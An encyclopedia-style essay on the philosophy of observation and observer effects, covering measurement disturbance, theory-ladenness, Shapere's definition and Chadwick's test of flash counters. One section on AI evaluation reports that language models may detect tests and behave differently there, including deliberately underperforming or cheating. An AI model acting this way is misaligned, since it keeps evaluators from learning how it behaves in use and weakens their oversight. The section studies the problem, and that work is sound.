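# Theories of observation and observer effects in science and AI evaluation

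## What observation, measurement and observer effects are

Observation means obtaining information about a thing through the senses or instruments. Every empirical science depends on it. Philosophers have studied it in detail since the early twentieth century but have not agreed on a general account of what it is, what makes it trustworthy, or how the observer fits into the theory being tested.

The target is the thing that someone observes, measures or tests. Observing the target sometimes changes it. A cold thermometer cools the water around it, and a driver who spots a speed camera slows down. Both are observer effects, which are changes in the target caused by the observation itself or by the target detecting that it is being observed. The observer then has information about the target under observation, but usually wants to know what it is like the rest of the time.

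### Observation and measurement

Philosophers disagree about what counts as observation, so even a short definition favors some views over others. Most accept that a person can observe the moons of Jupiter through a telescope, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009). Bas van Fraassen counted only what a human being could see unaided from the right place, which includes the moons, since an astronaut could go and look, but excludes microscopic things. Dudley Shapere used the term much more broadly, applying "direct observation" to physicists' detection of neutrinos, particles that reach the Earth from the interior of the sun.

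Measurement is a narrower term. It is an interaction whose outcome someone uses to assign a value to a property of the target. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement science, officially defines it in *VIM3 2.1 measurement* as the process of obtaining by experiment "quantity values that can reasonably be attributed to a quantity". This includes counting but excludes properties that only sort things into classes, such as blood group. The committee reconsidered the definition for the fourth edition and kept it in the draft, ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which went to a vote in April 2026. Philosophers are less settled on a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, most agree that measuring involves interacting with a concrete system to represent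 some aspect of it in abstract terms. But that description also fits a good deal of ordinary looking and talking, so it cannot serve as a definition.

What must the interaction be like? Curiel (2019), in *Schematizing the Observer and the Epistemic Content of Theories*, describes measurement as a coupling between two systems, the target and the measuring system, and sets four conditions on it:

- The two systems are distinct, in that some quantities of each evolve independently of the other.
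- The target has a fixed quantity whose value the measurement will determine.
- The measuring system has one or more quantities of its own from which one can compute that value.
- The process is quick compared with the pace at which the target changes.

A thermometer made from a bulb of gas meets all four conditions. The gas expands or contracts until it matches the temperature of its surroundings, its volume then gives that temperature, and it settles before outside influences have altered the target much. Nobody can measure entropy in this sense, because it does not couple to anything, so physicists calculate it from temperature and other quantities. The four conditions do not require the coupling to leave the target unchanged.

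An instrument's reading, such as the digits on a display or the marks on a questionnaire, is a fact about the instrument. A measurement outcome is a claim about the target, for example that an object has a mass of 20 grams, give or take 1 gram, with a probability of 68%. Inferring the outcome from the reading requires assumptions about the instrument, the target and the surroundings. Some of these assumptions come from calibration, which establishes how an instrument's readings relate to the quantity it is meant to measure.

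Suppose a nurse reads 39 °C off a thermometer and concludes that the patient has a fever. The conclusion depends on assumptions about how that type of thermometer responds to heat, where this one was placed and for how long. If one of those assumptions is false, the conclusion loses its support, even if the nurse never thought about it. Philosophers call this dependence of an observation or its meaning on theoretical assumptions theory-ladenness, and they argue about how much harm it does. They also distinguish data from phenomena. Data are the records an investigation produces, such as a column of slightly different temperatures from several samples of melting lead. Phenomena are the stable facts that investigators infer from the data, such as lead's melting point of about 327.5 °C.

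### Five demands on a theory of observation

In the 1920s, the laboratories of Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson disagreed about which elements give off charged particles under radioactive bombardment. Assistants in both laboratories watched a screen for the faint flashes that particles make when they strike it. Pettersson's assistants reported flashes from silicon, but Rutherford's did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and, without telling the assistants, repeatedly switched the equipment between its normal state and one in which no particle could hit the screen. The assistants reported flashes at close to the same rate in both conditions, which discredited their data.

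A full theory of observation would need five things, and the flashes are a fair test of each. It would need a criterion for what counts as observing, to determine whether the assistants observed particles, only flashes, or, when the particles were blocked, nothing at all. It would also need an account of the interaction, which here runs from the particle to the screen and then to the eye.

A theory of observation would also have to explain why a result deserves trust. Pettersson's assistants may have been sincere, but Chadwick's check points to a better standard: a count of flashes is evidence of particles only if the count would have been different without them. Psychology has no equivalent of blocking the particles, and the corresponding worry there is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures. A questionnaire can give highly repeatable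 scores without measuring that property.

The theory would also have to include the observer. The assistants' eyes and expectations helped to produce the numbers, although no theory of the atomic nucleus includes either. Howard Stein, a philosopher of physics, uses the phrase "schematizing the observer" for representing the observer or the instrument, however simply, inside a theory's model of an experiment. Finally, the theory would have to provide a way to correct distortions, or at least to tell when the data can only be thrown away.

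### Observer bias and observer effects

The problem in Pettersson's laboratory was observer bias, an error that affects what the observer records but not the target. The silicon was the same whoever watched the screen. Astronomers of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries had a milder form of this problem. They pressed a button when a star crossed a hairline in the telescope, and some reacted faster than others.

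An instrument can also distort an observation without affecting its target. The Earth's motion carries a telescope sideways while starlight travels down the tube, so the star appears displaced from its true position. Curiel uses this case, stellar aberration, to show that even a very simple correction requires including the instrument in the model, because astronomers must work out how the telescope was moving.

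An observer effect is a change in the target caused by observing it. There are three kinds: disturbances that researchers can calculate and remove, disturbances that cannot be reduced below a certain limit, and responses by a target that detects the test.

### A disturbance that arithmetic can remove

Take a cup holding 10 grams of water at 60 °C, and put into it a thermometer that has been lying in a room at 20 °C. An object's heat capacity is the energy it takes to warm that object by one degree. For the thermometer it is 4 joules per kelvin (J/K), and for the water 41.8 J/K. (A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius.) Heat flows from the water into the thermometer until both reach a common temperature *T*. If none escapes to the cup or the air, the heat that the water loses equals the heat that the thermometer gains:

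41.8 × (60 − *T*) = 4 × (*T* − 20)

This gives *T* = 2588 / 45.8, or about 56.5 °C. The thermometer correctly shows the water's temperature at that moment, but this is 3.5 degrees below the temperature the experimenter wanted to measure.

Measurement scientists have a word for the quantity that someone intends to measure: the measurand. A note in JCGM's *VIM3 2.3 measurand* warns that measuring may change the object, so that the quantity the instrument responds to differs from the measurand, and that "adequate correction is necessary". For the cup of water the correction is the same heat balance run backwards:

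original temperature = *T* + (4 / 41.8) × (*T* − 20) = 56.5 + 3.5 = 60 °C

JCGM's own example is a voltmeter that draws current from a battery and so lowers the voltage between the battery's terminals. If *V* is the reading, *r* the internal resistance of the battery and *R* that of the voltmeter, the undisturbed voltage is *V* × (1 + *r*/*R*). Much as with the thermometer, the size of the correction depends on a ratio between a property of the instrument and a property of the target.

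The correction is only as accurate as the numbers used to calculate it. If the experimenter knew only that the thermometer's heat capacity was between 3 and 5 J/K, a reading of 56.5 °C would put the original temperature between 59.1 and 60.9 °C. The experimenter could reduce this uncertainty by finding the heat capacity more precisely or by using a much smaller thermometer. One with a heat capacity of 0.04 J/K would cool the water by less than 0.04 °C.

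The experimenter can work out the water's starting temperature even without knowing how much water is in the cup. Adding a second, identical thermometer, also at 20 °C, would bring the temperature down to about 53.6 °C. The two readings together determine both the water's heat capacity and its starting temperature, so the disturbance itself provides information. This method would fail if heat leaked away at an unknown rate, or if anything else the equation leaves out affected the readings. A disturbance limits knowledge when nobody can model it, so a large one that follows a known law may do less harm than a small one that doesn't.

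### Lower limits, and targets that respond

In the classical physics of heat, a smaller thermometer always disturbs the water less, and the disturbance has no minimum. Quantum physics is the exception usually proposed. On the standard account, certain quantum measurements disturb the target by some minimum amount however good the apparatus, though physicists dispute exactly what the limit applies to.

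The remaining kind of effect depends mainly on how the target responds to the instrument. A target registers a test, consciously or not, when something in its internal state depends on whether a test is under way. The driver at the speed camera is one example. Pettersson's assistants could easily have been another. They were the targets during Chadwick's visit, and people who know that a visitor is checking their work may well watch the screen differently. Chadwick's check worked partly because he kept it from them.

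AI language models are the newest case. Evaluation means testing a model to learn its abilities or behaviour, and deployment is its ordinary use. Developers rely on evaluations when deciding whether to release a model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, identifies a "silent assumption" in safety benchmarks that behaviour under test conditions is a reliable stand-in for behaviour in deployment. In measurement science terms, the measurand is the model's behaviour in deployment, but evaluators measure its behaviour in the evaluation.

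A model shows evaluation awareness when it distinguishes tests from ordinary use, whether or not it says so. Definitions vary a little. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the capability to tell the two settings apart, separate from any propensity to consider whether it is being tested and act on the answer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies the term to models that condition their reasoning or responses on signs of a test, so its definition includes a change in behaviour. The first, narrower definition is more useful because it leaves open whether recognising a test changes anything, which experiments can then determine. Even this definition may cover more than one phenomenon. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) proposes treating evaluation awareness as a collection of partly related phenomena, some internal and some behavioural.

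Evaluation awareness is easiest to detect when it is verbalised, meaning that the model states in its written reasoning or answer that it is in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often such statements appear in the developers' safety evaluations and in deployment traffic. A high rate in the evaluations suggests that the scenarios look contrived, but a low rate is much weaker evidence that they look realistic because, as the report notes, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

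AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can tell tests from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly, though the evidence on how much this matters in practice is mixed. Correcting for this is harder than correcting for a cold thermometer, which always makes hot water read low. A model that detects a test might behave better, as Li and colleagues point out, or worse, because it recognises that actions in a simulation have no consequences. In a test of ability, it might deliberately underperform or cheat. The evaluator may therefore not know even the direction of the error. Water also obeys the same law of heat with or without a thermometer in it, but nobody has a comparable equation linking a model's behaviour in a test to its behaviour elsewhere.

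Philosophers have taken three main views of what science needs from a theory of observation. The first is that observation can have a single definition for all science. The logical empiricist Carl Hempel looked for one in publicly checkable facts, such as a pointer lining up with a mark on a dial. The second is that science needs good data but not a theory of observation. John Norton argues along these lines in *Terminal obsession* that empiricism does not need a fixed end-point called experience. The third, which Curiel develops from Stein, is that each theory must include a model of its own observer. Other disputes cut across all three views: whether measuring must disturb the target, what happens when the target responds to the test, and whether anyone can correct the resulting distortion.

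## The view that observation can be defined once for all science

The best argument for a single definition of observation is that scientists use observation to settle disagreements between theories, which works only if both sides accept the same things as observations. If each theory had its own definition, its supporters could dismiss any awkward result as not really observed, and scientists could never settle the disagreement by testing. Anyone who treats observation as a neutral way to choose between theories should therefore be able to define it in terms that do not already favour one of them.

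The logical empiricists, a group of philosophers centred on Vienna and Berlin in the 1920s and 1930s, also had a political reason to want a single definition of observation. Some Nazis claimed that Jews and "Aryans" think so differently that German students should not have to learn Einstein's kind of physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logical empiricists replied that observational evidence should decide between theories, and that nobody's ethnicity affects what follows from that evidence.

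### Private experiences and public pointers

The logical empiricists thought of a theory as a system of sentences. Since a sentence can follow from or contradict only other sentences, testing a theory meant deriving a sentence about what an observer should find, then comparing it with a sentence reporting what the observer did find. The derivation used the theory's laws, a description of the starting conditions, and rules linking theoretical words such as "charge" to observational ones. This left open the question of what the observers' reports describe.

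Phenomenalists answered that observation reports describe the observer's own experience. A chemist who says that a litmus solution turned red could be wrong about the solution, but can hardly be wrong that it looked red. On this view, science should start from the reports least likely to be mistaken, because nobody should be more confident in a conclusion than in the best reasons for it. Rudolf Carnap tried to carry out a version of this programme in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928), which sketches a translation of scientific statements into a language of experience. Few philosophers now believe that the translation would always preserve truth, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, and by 1936 Carnap did not believe it either.

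Reports of experience also make poor evidence. People's words for how things look are too coarse for tests that depend on fine differences. And because experiences are private, a second chemist who hears that the solution looked red cannot check whether the first chemist's experience of red matches her own.

Carl Hempel proposed that observation sentences should instead report public facts about physical objects, such as a change in the colour of a patient's skin or the clicking of a Geiger counter. This gives a usable criterion for observation and a reason for trust, since other people can look too. But as Hempel himself pointed out in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation* (1945), most scientific laws do not mention such facts. One of his examples concerns polarised light, which vibrates in a single plane. A layer of quartz rotates that plane by an angle that depends on the quartz's thickness.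 An experimenter sees dials and bright or dark patches, and needs optical theory to infer the angle of polarisation from them. The logical empiricists hoped for a universal observation language, with rules connecting it to every such law, but nobody found one and most philosophers of science have stopped looking.

It is also hard to say where the public facts end. Carnap (1966) noted that physicists call a quantity observable if they can measure it by a fairly simple procedure. A philosopher might object that we observe only an ammeter's pointer at the mark 5.3 and infer the strength of the electric current. The two agree about the circuit and the ammeter, so no further experiment will settle their dispute.

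Everyone in a room can agree on an instrument's reading even when the instrument has changed what it measures, as when a thermometer cools the water in a cup. Hempel's criterion does not address this interaction, so it offers no way to correct the reading.

### What a person could perceive unaided

Bas van Fraassen separated the observable from the unobservable by asking which things can be observed, rather than what language observers should use. According to his constructive empiricism, science aims only at theories that are true about observable things, and accepting a theory requires believing only that it is true about those things. A physicist can therefore work with electrons while remaining agnostic about whether they exist.

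Van Fraassen's test is that a thing is observable if there are circumstances in which we would observe it, were it present to us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* notes that he offered this only as "a rough guide to the avoidance of fallacies". As a definition it would be circular, because it uses the word "observe". In *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001) he supplied a definition, equating observation with perception, and perception with what people can do without instruments.

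The moons of Jupiter pass the test because astronauts could visit them. In 1980 van Fraassen went further and called looking at them through a telescope a clear case of observation. Ahmed (2025), in *The epistemological status of the direct and indirect observation distinction*, compares this with van Fraassen's later statement that detecting things with instruments does not generally count as observing them. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though the moons are observable under either one.

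Microbes do not count as observable, because no journey would let a person see one with the naked eye. Someone at a microscope sees an image, which van Fraassen compares to a rainbow. Two people see a rainbow in different places, so it is not a physical arch, yet cameras record it. He calls such things "public hallucinations". Unlike with a rainbow, we can consistently take a microscope image for a picture of a real object, but van Fraassen denies that we must. We can check a tree's reflection in a lake by looking at the tree, but we cannot check the image of a microbe this way. He treated subatomic particles similarly. A. J. Ayer, reviewing van Fraassen's 1980 book in the London Review of Books, explains that, for van Fraassen, physicists detect particles in a cloud chamber by observable means without observing the particles themselves.

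Paul Churchland objected that van Fraassen's view treats size and distance differently for no good reason. Humans happen to be able to change their location but not their size. Beliefs about a planet in a distant galaxy go beyond anything people have perceived, just as beliefs about electrons do, and both rely on inferences that could fail. Churchland also imagined humanoids born with an electron microscope attached to the left eye. They would count viruses among the things they see. On van Fraassen's view, a human looking through an ordinary electron microscope could not, although the two would be functionally the same. Van Fraassen replied that viruses would become observable if we admitted the humanoids to our "epistemic community", the group whose science is in question. The reply is consistent, but it makes what counts as observable depend on who belongs to the community, and two sides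 in a dispute might not agree on that.

Ian Hacking's objection was more practical. A machine makes metal grids of the same shape in smaller and smaller sizes, until they are too small to see with the naked eye. Microscopes that work on quite different physical principles all show the tiny grids in the shape the machine was set to produce. Hacking thought it absurd to put this down to coincidence. Van Fraassen answered that Hacking was assuming what he needed to prove, that the machine had succeeded in making the tiny grids. He also argued that persistent agreement between instruments need not have a true explanation.

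An agnostic can hold that position consistently, but it is of little use in a laboratory. If two microbiologists disagree about whether a clot on a slide is part of the cell or a product of the staining, they need to know how the stain and the microscope work. Learning that the clot is unobservable either way does not help them. Van Fraassen's test supplies a criterion and brings in the observer, since he leaves it to science to discover what human beings can perceive. But it does not explain why one microscope image deserves more trust than another, or how to correct a bad one. Curiel rejects the division between observable and theoretical altogether.

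### Whether theory gets into the seeing

Even when everyone agrees that a thing is observable, it may look different to people with different theories. The example of the clot on the slide comes from Hanson's *Patterns of Discovery* (1965). In the book's best-known example, Johannes Kepler, who thought that the Earth moves round the Sun, and Tycho Brahe, who thought that the Sun moves round the Earth, watch the sunrise from a hill. Hanson asks whether they see the same thing.

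Hanson rejected the natural view that observers who see different things have the same visual data and interpret them differently. He denied that seeing has these two stages. A line drawing of a cube seems to flip between a view from above and a view from below, but the viewer does not notice any act of interpreting. Nobody is ever halfway through interpreting the cube, as a historian can be halfway through interpreting a war. Hanson asked what could count as evidence for an interpretation that is said to be instantaneous and unconscious.

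He concluded that seeing is a "theory-laden" undertaking, because knowledge is part of it from the start. To see an X-ray tube is to see that it would smash if dropped and that its target will get extremely hot. A baby looking at the same tube sees neither. Similarly, Tycho sees the Sun beginning its daily journey, while Kepler sees the horizon turning away from a stationary Sun.

Hanson's argument is about the concept of seeing, and it weakens the idea that observation can be used to judge neutrally between theories less than it first appears to. He allowed that Kepler and Tycho both see a bright disc above a horizon and might draw it identically. Both could accept that drawing as a record. It does not settle which of their theories is right, but other shared records might.

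Thomas Kuhn's argument drew on a psychology experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some of them with the wrong colours. People shown a black four of hearts reported a red one, and needed repeated exposures before they could describe the card correctly. Kuhn took this to mean that scientists with different concepts literally see different things. Siegel and Silins point out in *Theory Dependence and Observation* that the experiment does not establish this, because expectation may have affected what people believed about the card without affecting how it looked. Belief and appearance can differ, as when two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads pointing inwards and the other with arrowheads pointing outwards, still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

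History also counts against the stronger versions of Kuhn's claim. Before Venus crossed the face of the Sun in 1874, astronomers trained hard on models to spot the "black drop", an apparent stretching of the planet's image, but Siegel and Silins report that most of them did not see it. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier had incompatible theories of combustion but tested the quality of a gas in the same way. They let the gas into a tube of water, added nitric oxide and noted how far the water level changed. They reported the same water levels, though Priestley took the change as a measure of phlogiston, the substance he thought burning bodies give off, and Lavoisier came to take it as a measure of oxygen.

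Expectations sometimes distort observations. In 1875 Arthur Worthington began studying splashes by drawing what he saw when a flash of light lit up a falling drop, and he drew neat, symmetrical crowns. When he switched to photography in 1894, he was shocked to find irregular splashes. He went back to his old drawings and found that he had recorded some irregular splashes but dismissed them as accidents. The camera relied on theories too, but not on Worthington's belief that splashes were symmetrical.

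Peter Kosso develops this last point in "Observation" (1998), an entry in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. An observation can depend on theory without depending on the theory under test. For example, a trial of a fever drug may rely on the theory that mercury expands when heated, but that theory does not imply that the drug works. This independence matters because a theory would pass every test if scientists could use it both to select the evidence and to justify trusting that evidence.

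Independence of this kind is enough to avoid circularity, but it often isn't necessary. Robert Millikan designed his measurements of the electron's charge on the assumption that all electrons have the same charge, but he could still have found that they did not. The case is harder for the LIGO and Virgo observatories, which detect gravitational waves, because physicists use models based on general relativity to extract the signals they then use to test general relativity. They can subtract the modelled signal and check that only noise remains, or check whether the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal give the same values for the properties of the black holes that produced it. Either check could count against general relativity, even though physicists used the theory to extract the signal.

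This partly explains why theory-laden observations can deserve trust, but it does not define observation. Siegel and Silins say that a theory of which kinds of theory-dependence are troubling remains unfinished. It does, however, rule out a single definition of observation as the part of science that contains no theory.

### Shapere's definition

Dudley Shapere offered a definition that puts theory to work. In *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy* (1982) he examined an experiment to detect neutrinos from the Sun, which physicists described as directly observing the Sun's centre. He thought that they were right, and that philosophers had gone wrong by confusing observation with perception. On his definition, an entity *x* is directly observed if two conditions hold:

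1. An "appropriate receptor" receives information.
2. That information comes from *x*, its source, and reaches the receptor "directly, i.e., without interference".

If both conditions can hold, *x* is directly observable. The receptor can be a person or an apparatus.

Light and neutrinos from the Sun's centre illustrate the second condition. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The Particle Sleuths*, the physicist Paul Langacker explains that the Sun is so dense that light produced in the core takes about 10,000 years to reach the surface. After so many collisions, physicists can learn little from that light about the reactions that produced it. Neutrinos hardly interact with anything and "come right out". On Shapere's definition, physicists directly observe the centre through neutrinos but not through light.

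An empiricist might object that the neutrino experiment involves far too much calculation to count as observation. Shapere replied that calculation alone does not disqualify it, and that there must be a specific reason to doubt the result. He thought the neutrinos' undisturbed journey removed one such reason.

Nola (1986), in *Observation and Growth in Scientific Knowledge*, applies the definition to a car's petrol gauge. The petrol is the source, the gauge is the receptor, and a float and an electric circuit carry the information between them. By seeing that the needle is at zero, a driver sees that the tank is empty. The driver relies on the conditional statement that if the gauge reads zero under the right conditions, the tank is empty. These conditions, which include a charged battery and a working float, must hold, but the driver need not know what they are. Experience may be enough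 to establish the conditional for a petrol gauge, but establishing one for a neutrino detector requires theories of the source, the transmission and the receptor.

The same structure fits the discovery of pulsars, stars that emit regular radio pulses. Jocelyn Bell spotted what she called a "patch of scruff" in the pen tracings on hundreds of feet of chart paper. From such tracings she and her colleagues concluded that the source lay at a fixed position in the sky and pulsed about every 1.337 seconds. Nola says they observed the pulsar, although they never saw it.

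Of the attempts so far, Shapere's covers the most. It gives a criterion, describes the interaction, and links trust to the quality of the channel between source and receptor. The range of observable things can also grow as science does without changing the definition. It includes the observer, but only as a receptor.

In *Shapere on Observation* (1992), Linden identified a flaw in the definition. "Without interference" is absolute, but Shapere's examples are matters of probability. A neutrino from the sun's core will very probably escape without a collision, and a particle of light almost certainly will not. Linden considered three features of the examples on which Shapere might have based a definition, and argued that only one was plausible, namely how much the information is altered. But even after rewriting the definition in those terms, Linden found that something could meet it and still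 not be an observation.

Neutrinos are a worse example of an undisturbed channel than Shapere could have known. They come in three types, called flavours, and can change flavour as they travel. This helps to explain why, for three decades, detectors recorded fewer solar neutrinos than physicists expected. Part of the change happens inside the Sun, because electron neutrinos interact more strongly with solar matter than the other flavours do, according to Physics Today's *To catch a solar neutrino, search at night*. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory measured the total for all flavours, which agreed very well with the standard model of the Sun, according to Physics Today's *Direct measurement of the Sun's total neutrino output confirms flavor metamorphosis*.

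On a strict reading, solar neutrinos do not meet Shapere's second condition, since the Sun affects them before they leave it. They are still excellent evidence about its core, because physicists can calculate what the Sun does to them. Shapere's definition does not allow for this kind of correction, because it requires the signal to arrive unaltered. Measuring the amount of alteration, as Linden proposed, would not quite solve this problem, because what matters, as with the thermometer in the cup, is whether anyone can calculate the effect.

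Ahmed suggests why no condition of this type could be sufficient. Neutrinos pass through rocks as well as detectors, and if an interaction were enough, observation would be happening everywhere in nature. Observation also requires somebody who is trying to find something out and who understands the result. Ahmed considers replacing that person with an artificial system that captures the signal, analyses it and writes the report, and concedes that it would be hard to deny that such a system had observed something. But it would be difficult to establish the system's reliability if nobody could follow how it processed the data.

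### Whether direct observation is better

Shapere criticised the empiricists but kept their assumption that direct observation deserves more trust than indirect observation. Ahmed argues that direct observation is not always more trustworthy. "Direct" describes a method, such as looking at a thing without an instrument or receiving a signal straight from it. How far to trust the result depends on the reliability of the method and the quality of the theories behind it, which vary from case to case.

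Temperature is a good example. People first trusted thermoscopes, the forerunners of thermometers, because their readings agreed with how hot things felt. Later, these indirect measurements became better than direct sensation, and scientists used them to correct what people felt.

Galileo's observation of mountains on the Moon shows the reverse problem. Light travelled from the Moon to his telescope without interference, so by Shapere's definition he observed the mountains directly, but many of his contemporaries doubted that they existed. Galileo had tested the telescope on objects on Earth. To interpret the bright and dark patches as mountains, he also had to assume that the Moon reflects sunlight much as the Earth does. His critics did not accept that assumption, so direct observation in Shapere's sense did not settle whether the patches were mountains.

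Ahmed's third case is a proposal to photograph planets around other stars by using the Sun as a lens. The Sun's gravity bends passing light, and a telescope placed at least 650 times Earth's distance from the Sun could collect it. The scientists behind the plan call this direct imaging. Shapere's account gives no clear answer on whether the Sun is part of the instrument, because it does not say where the receptor begins. If the Sun is part of the instrument, then the instrument includes a component that nobody can adjust or test as they would a telescope. If it is not, the image reaches the telescope by way of another object, and astronomers must make inferences about that object.

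The philosopher Jamee Elder defends a narrower distinction, between direct and indirect detection, which she applies mainly to gravitational waves. In the 1970s and early 1980s, astronomers inferred that these waves exist from radio signals showing that a pair of orbiting stars was losing energy. In 2016, LIGO and Virgo announced what they called the first direct detection. Elder points out that physicists can adjust and test LIGO, which they built, but not a pair of stars. Confidence in the direct result therefore rests mainly on models of the detector, while confidence in the indirect result also requires a model of the stars. She does not say that direct detection is always better.

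Ahmed replies that Elder conflates two criteria, whether scientists can intervene on the apparatus and how much the result depends on models of something else. The LIGO case does show that these can differ, since physicists can test the detector as much as they like but still rely on models of colliding black holes to interpret its signals. Elder's distinction remains useful for finding out which assumptions a result depends on and which of them scientists can test by experiment, but it does not rank one result above the other. Ahmed concludes that it may be better to drop the words "direct" and "indirect" when judging scientific observations. Some philosophers would also drop "observation" and talk only about data.

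## The view that science needs good data, not a theory of observation

Philosophers who would rather talk about data than observation think that science manages well without a definition of observation. Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, argued that most scientific theories do not predict or explain anything that people observe, so the dispute about what counts as observable matters much less than either side had supposed. Scientists need to know whether their records are reliable evidence about what they are studying, and they can usually find this out case by case.

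### The melting point of lead

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave "lead melts at 327 °C" as an example of a law about observable things. Bogen and Woodward replied that nobody observes this. An experimenter puts powdered lead into a thin tube, fixes a temperature sensor to the outside, heats the tube and takes a reading when the lead changes colour. The lead and the sensor always differ slightly in temperature because of the gap between them, and the experimenter cannot tell exactly when the melting starts. Repeated readings therefore scatter, even with the same thermometer and sample.

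Suppose that five runs give 327.3, 327.9, 327.4, 327.6 and 327.3 °C. Their mean is 327.5 °C, which is not one of the five readings. The standard error, which indicates how far the mean is likely to be from the true value, is the standard deviation of the readings divided by the square root of their number:

0.25 / √5 ≈ 0.11

The experimenter can report a melting point of 327.5 ± 0.1 °C. This result is sound if the disturbances that scatter the readings are independent, roughly equal in size, additive, and as likely to raise a reading as to lower it. These are statistical assumptions, and a theory of perception would not help to check them.

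The readings are data and the melting point is a phenomenon. A theory of how lead atoms fit together can explain why lead melts at about 327.5 °C, but not why the second run gave 327.9 °C, because that also depended on the purity of the sample, the fit of the sensor and the experimenter's attention. Other data have stranger causes. When Bernard Katz recorded electrical signals in nerve fibres, his equipment also picked up the footsteps of his teacher, A. V. Hill, on the stairs outside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

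A phenomenon should show up in more than one kind of data. In 1973 two groups of physicists detected weak neutral currents, a type of interaction between subatomic particles. The group at CERN, near Geneva, had about 290,000 photographs of particle tracks, and roughly 100 of them seemed to be evidence of the currents. The group at the American laboratory now called Fermilab used electronic detectors, and counted 8 of about 330 records from its crucial run as evidence. The two kinds of data looked nothing alike and had different sources of error. Bogen and Woodward note that scientists rightly suspect an effect that appears with only one specialised technique, since the technique may be producing it.

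Scientists do sometimes have to explain a single piece of data. In April 1912, while measuring the electron's charge, Millikan wrote "Publish" beside his results for one drop of oil. After calculating a charge that disagreed with his other values, he wrote "Won't work". He never published the result or gave a reason for leaving it out. A scientist who discards a reading needs to explain what went wrong with it, because otherwise the remaining data will tend to confirm whatever the scientist expected.

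Sabina Leonelli has challenged another part of the distinction between data and phenomena. Bogen and Woodward tie data to the experiment that produced them and think that only phenomena hold more widely. Leonelli argues that data can also be used in other settings if archivists and database curators prepare them properly. Climate scientists, for instance, combine measurements from ice cores and tree rings with entries from sea captains' logbooks. The captains' readings had local causes, as Bogen and Woodward would expect, yet scientists have found uses for them that the captains could not have foreseen. She keeps the distinction but adds that, for data to be good, someone must also preserve the information about how they were produced.

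### Why "was it observed?" can be an idle question

In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz measured how fast a signal travels along a nerve. The interval he had to time was too short for anyone to perceive, and no magnifying glass could make it visible. He arranged for an electric current to flow during the interval and deflect a needle, then calculated the duration from the size of the deflection.

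Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) of the brain involves many more steps. Brief magnetic pulses cause protons in the blood and other tissue to emit radio signals, which fade at a rate that depends on how much oxygen the blood carries. Software uses the signals to estimate the oxygen level in each small region. Blood just downstream of active neurons carries more oxygen than blood near resting ones, so the software can estimate neural activity and colour in a picture of the brain.

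Van Fraassen would say that a researcher looking at an fMRI image does not observe brain activity, while Shapere's broad definition might allow that they do. Neither answer helps the researcher decide whether a bright patch reflects real activity in the brain. That depends on how closely blood oxygen follows neural activity, how accurately the software locates each signal, and how it treats noise. Nora Boyd and James Bogen's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on theory and observation concludes that observation is neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of access to the brain that makes fMRI data useful.

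### Chadwick in Vienna

James Chadwick's test of the flash counters in Hans Pettersson's laboratory is a common example of scientists settling a dispute about data without a theory of observation. The usual summary simplifies what happened. In *The Radioactivists*, Hughes (1993) reconstructs the visit from Chadwick's letters to Rutherford at the time.

By 1927 the Vienna and Cambridge groups disagreed mainly about whether carbon gives off protons when struck by alpha particles, which are heavier charged particles from a radioactive source. The Vienna group believed it did. Chadwick arrived in Vienna on 7 December and argued loudly for several days. On the Saturday evening he watched a trial run with carbon and saw no protons, but two of the Viennese observers counted a few.

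The counters were three young women. Pettersson told Chadwick that men got bored with the work. In the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of James Chadwick by Charles Weiner* (1969), Chadwick recalled that Pettersson also preferred women because he expected them not to think while counting, which would make them more reliable. Chadwick noticed that the counters always knew what was happening in the experiment.

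On Monday 12 December, with Pettersson absent, Chadwick took charge. He told Rutherford that he had not changed the apparatus. He decided the order of the counts, and he did not tell the women how much absorbing material was in the particles' path or when he had cut off the alpha particles. In the first four conditions below, the absorber was thick enough to stop alpha particles that bounced off the carbon, so only protons should have reached the screen.

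| Condition | Flashes in each 20-second count | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha particles on, 8.3 mm of absorption | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 |
| Alpha particles on, 14.7 mm | 3, 3, 0, 1, 2 | 1.8 |
| Alpha particles on, 36.3 mm | 1, 5, 1, 0 | 1.75 |
| Alpha particles on, 76.6 mm | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Alpha particles cut off | 1, 0, 3, 3, 0, 6, 2, 3 | 2.25 |

The women reported slightly more flashes with the alpha particles cut off than with them on, but the numbers are so small that chance could easily account for the difference. They are also too small to rule out a few protons from carbon, and Chadwick told Rutherford only that there were probably not many. The three zeros are harder to explain. If the women had been imagining about two flashes per count throughout, the chance of three blank counts in a row would have been less than one in a hundred. Perhaps the rate of false flashes changed during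 the evening, or perhaps some of the flashes were real.

Chadwick repeated the test the next day under slightly different conditions and got the same result. Pettersson was furious. Stefan Meyer, the director of the institute, offered to retract the Vienna results publicly, but Chadwick preferred to let the matter drop. Hughes writes that, as a result, nobody outside the two laboratories knew for almost two years that both had stopped trusting counts of flashes made by eye.

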